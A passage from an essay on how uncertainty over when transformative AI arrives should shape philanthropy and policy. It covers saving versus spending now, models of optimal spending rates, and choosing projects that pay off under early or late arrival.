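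American limits on chip exports to China are a possible example of a policy whose success depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives soon, the limits may help the United States keep its lead. But Ord points out that by 2035 China could have had 13 years to build up its own chip industry in response, and the limits might then have helped China get ahead. Whether an American lead would be good for the long-run future is a separate question.

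Barnett's case for faster AI rests partly on this kind of ignorance. He observes that experts still disagree about the effects of housing policy over twenty or thirty years, despite having a great deal of data. Someone who wants to slow AI down for the sake of the distant future would have to show that the delay makes a permanent and predictable difference, not just that it postpones a world run by AI.

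A commenter on Barnett's essay replies that some distant effects are easier to predict than others. An observer five million years ago couldn't have foreseen cities or aircraft. But if told that a much more intelligent relative of the chimpanzee was about to evolve, the observer might have guessed that it would come to dominate and that chimpanzees would probably decline. This is a fair point about who will hold power, but it helps less in choosing between two ways of regulating AI that both leave people in charge.

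Uncertainty also weakens the case for some kinds of work more than others. People can be confident that a treatment for a dangerous virus will save lives without knowing what the world will be like in 2300. They have much less reason to be confident about which country should lead in AI or what rights to give machines. MacAskill admits that many of his proposals for improving the long-run future may be misguided or even harmful, and thinks the most important next step is often more research.

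### The case for patience

Research takes time, which is a reason to save money until the research has produced some answers. The money also grows in the meantime. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 becomes $17 million in two centuries, as 80,000 Hours (2020) noted when introducing an interview with the economist Philip Trammell.

The money grows much less relative to everyone else's wealth. MacAskill calculates that if investments return one percentage point more than the economy grows, the money's share of the world economy will be only about seven times as large after 200 years. The 17,000-fold increase may be the better guide for buying malaria nets, as long as nets stay cheap and people still need them. The sevenfold increase is more relevant for winning elections or persuading governments, where a donor competes with other people's money.

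Trammell argues for patience on the grounds that most people would rather have benefits sooner, so borrowers pay extra to anyone willing to wait. A donor who cares as much about people in 2200 as about people today receives that extra payment but doesn't mind the delay.

Other donors' impatience gives a patient donor another reason to save. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, considered funders who support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, the patient ones spend nothing at first and the impatient ones spend nothing later. Suppose an impatient foundation pays for this decade's best projects. A small patient fund can add little by paying for the next-best ones, but after the foundation has spent its money, the fund can pay for the best projects of a later decade. The smaller the fund's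 share of the total money, the more it gains by waiting rather than spending on the foundation's schedule.

The people who receive the money could also invest it. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who put it in an index fund that earns 7 percent a year. After a century they or their descendants would have about $8.7 trillion, as much as if a foundation had invested it for them. If they would rather spend it today, it isn't obvious that a donor should overrule them. A defender of patient philanthropy could answer that people sometimes care too little about their descendants, who can't object. That answer is somewhat persuasive when the money is meant for people in the distant future, but much less so when the aim is to help a hungry family now.

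### Saving when AI may arrive soon

A donor whose chance to help ends in twenty years cannot use two centuries of investment growth. At 5 percent a year, money grows only about 2.7-fold in twenty years, and it might still be invested when the decisive moment passes.

Suppose an AI transition would end the donor's opportunities and has the same chance of arriving each year. Even odds by 2038, Ord's median date, imply a yearly chance of about 5.6 percent. A dollar saved for one year then has an expected useful value of

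1.05 × 0.944 ≈ 0.99 dollars,

so waiting loses about 1 percent a year. With even odds by 2060, the yearly chance is about 2 percent, and waiting gains almost 3 percent a year. An ordinary investor's return is thus close to the point where the date of AI decides the matter.

Investments in AI could earn much more than 5 percent. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times their investment. They don't treat AGI as a deadline for spending, because during an intelligence explosion donors could pay for AI researchers instead of hiring people slowly, and could direct them to neglected work such as defences against engineered diseases. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might also find extraordinary bargains.

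A tenfold return justifies waiting only if the good each dollar can do falls less than tenfold. Ten dollars later do twice as much good as one dollar now if each does a fifth as much good as it would today, but only half as much if each does a twentieth.

The donor must also still own the investments and be able to use them. *Dos Capital* lists conditions for today's investors to keep their wealth once AI and robots can replace all human labour. For example, people must remain the main owners of capital, and governments must respect private property without limit and avoid much redistribution. Governments may well decide otherwise, and *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) examines proposals for sharing the gains if many people lose their jobs and the owners of capital receive more of the world's income.

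Losing property is a smaller problem for this plan than losing influence. An even chance of losing everything cuts an expected tenfold return to fivefold, which may still be worth waiting for. But if the transition fixes the long-run future before the donor spends anything, even a hundredfold return can't buy any influence over it. A donor saving mainly to help people alive in 2050 has less reason to worry about losing influence, since a world with a settled government could still contain sick or poor people.

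Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objects that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as well. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might spend about 5 percent of their money before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund recommends 30 to 50 percent. In its example, a donor's billion dollars would be half of this year's funding. If the donor waits for the billion to grow to 10 billion, other donors might by then be giving a trillion dollars a year, reducing the donor's share to about 1 percent.

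How much this matters depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. Total funding in the example grows about 500-fold. If a dollar's effect falls in proportion to total funding raised to the power η, each later dollar does 1/500^η as much good as a dollar today, assuming the opportunities are otherwise equally good. With η at 0.5, a dollar that has grown to ten does less than half as much good as it would have done now. With η at 0.25, it does about twice as much. Giving now and waiting do equal good when η is about 0.37. Manifund's assumption that impact depends only on a donor's share of the total is equivalent to an η of 1, which makes waiting look very bad.

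Some opportunities also disappear on known dates. *We need unhobbled donors*, written a few months before the midterm elections of November 2026, argued that a dollar spent that year could buy things that a dollar in 2028 could not. Those elections are over, so donors can no longer support candidates in them, however much their AI shares are worth. New organisations also need time to learn what works, and MacAskill himself worries that this learning may have to happen step by step in the real world, however much AI labour donors can buy.

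People also disagree about saving because they have different aims. A commenter on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* observes that MacAskill expects futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in value. Someone who wants to influence which of those futures comes about may find the best opportunities during the transition, but money that arrives after the dangerous systems exist may be too late for someone who mainly wants to prevent AI from killing everyone.

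Saving has other risks, including that donors may become less altruistic as their fortunes grow. To guard against this, MacAskill and Davidson suggest giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, because one of today's best projects can use all of a $1,000 gift but not all of a $10 billion one.

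Cook and Corlouer tried to work out the best spending rate for the whole AI safety community, which they modelled as a single funder. This table shows the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030, depending on the median date of AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI go well.

| Difficulty | AGI around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
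| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The actual rate in 2022 was at most 3 percent, lower than every figure in the table. If the problem is hard, the funder should spend quickly when AGI is near, because there is no time to build up resources, but when AGI is far off it should save until it has enough money to make a real difference. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best rate within a few decades of the median date is only about 3 percent a year. That model counts the good that leftover money can do after AGI, which favours saving. Both models show that a single rule for all arrival dates would waste money, though neither shows what donors should do today.

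### Planning for early and late arrival

A plan that depends on when AI arrives has to take account of both the probability of each date and how much good people can do if it is correct. Forethought calls the amount of good leverage and compares it for full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. The comparison covers two kinds of work:

- *Preventing an AI takeover.* Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if AI doesn't take over.
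- *Improving a future that people control.* Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI doesn't take over.

Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 percent better if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. It estimates that automation in 2035 would make such a future 55 to 90 percent better than automation in 2045, because authoritarian governments such as China's might have more influence by then. Preventing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 case is therefore worth as much as preventing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

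A researcher who already understands AI takeover risk may be able to reduce it more if AI comes early, because there won't be time to train many others. A funder usually can't, because new organisations take time to grow. So Forethought thinks people who can work on takeover risk immediately should focus on earlier dates than funders, within a range of about two to ten years. Work on improving a future that people control probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away, when a takeover is less likely. Forethought presents these results as rough, and they depend heavily on political judgments about China and the United States.

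| Work | When it helps most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans based on today's safety methods | Early arrival | Those methods may soon be out of date |
| Teaching AI safety to school and university students | Late arrival | Students need years to begin their careers |
| Supporting candidates for junior political offices | Late arrival | They need time to reach more powerful positions |
| Building an AI safety community in China | Late arrival | It will take a long time, and China may matter more by then |
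| Safety research aimed at an early date | Early arrival, with some benefit later | The researchers can move on to other problems |

People may give up on slow projects too readily. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at one in five, which would leave a new book with 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent should still write the book if it would do more than twice as much good as the best quick project. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice* because he feared that AGI was too close, and he now considers it one of the best things he has done.

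Fewer people work on AI risk now than probably will later, which makes immediate work more valuable. Taking this into account, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may be doing too little that would help later.

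Thinking that a problem can't be solved quickly is rarely a good reason to ignore the possibility that AGI arrives soon. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who expects AGI soon should save for the less likely case of late arrival only if success is very unlikely with early AGI and much more likely after a few decades of preparation. Little else must threaten the value of waiting, and influence over AI developers must also either stay affordable or be unimportant.

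A project that helps moderately whether AI arrives early or late may be better than one that helps a lot in only one case. Suppose one project does 10 units of good if AI arrives early and none if it arrives late, another does the reverse, and a third does 6 units in either case. The third has the highest expected value whenever the chance of early arrival is between 40 and 60 percent. A large community could also divide its money between the first two, but an organisation that can run only one project has a good reason to choose the third, because its value doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

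Public statements also need to make sense in both cases. Ord worries that if people name a single year and nothing happens, others will dismiss their warnings even though the danger remains. He also advises against abandoning principles to please the politicians or companies now in charge, because others may be in charge by 2035.

Institutions can allow for uncertainty by making commitments temporary. MacAskill suggests that new laws about space resources or the rights of AI systems should expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years. If AI makes society change much faster, the period could instead depend on how much computation has taken place. Countries used a similar approach in the 1960s to create Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. They began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary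 terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.
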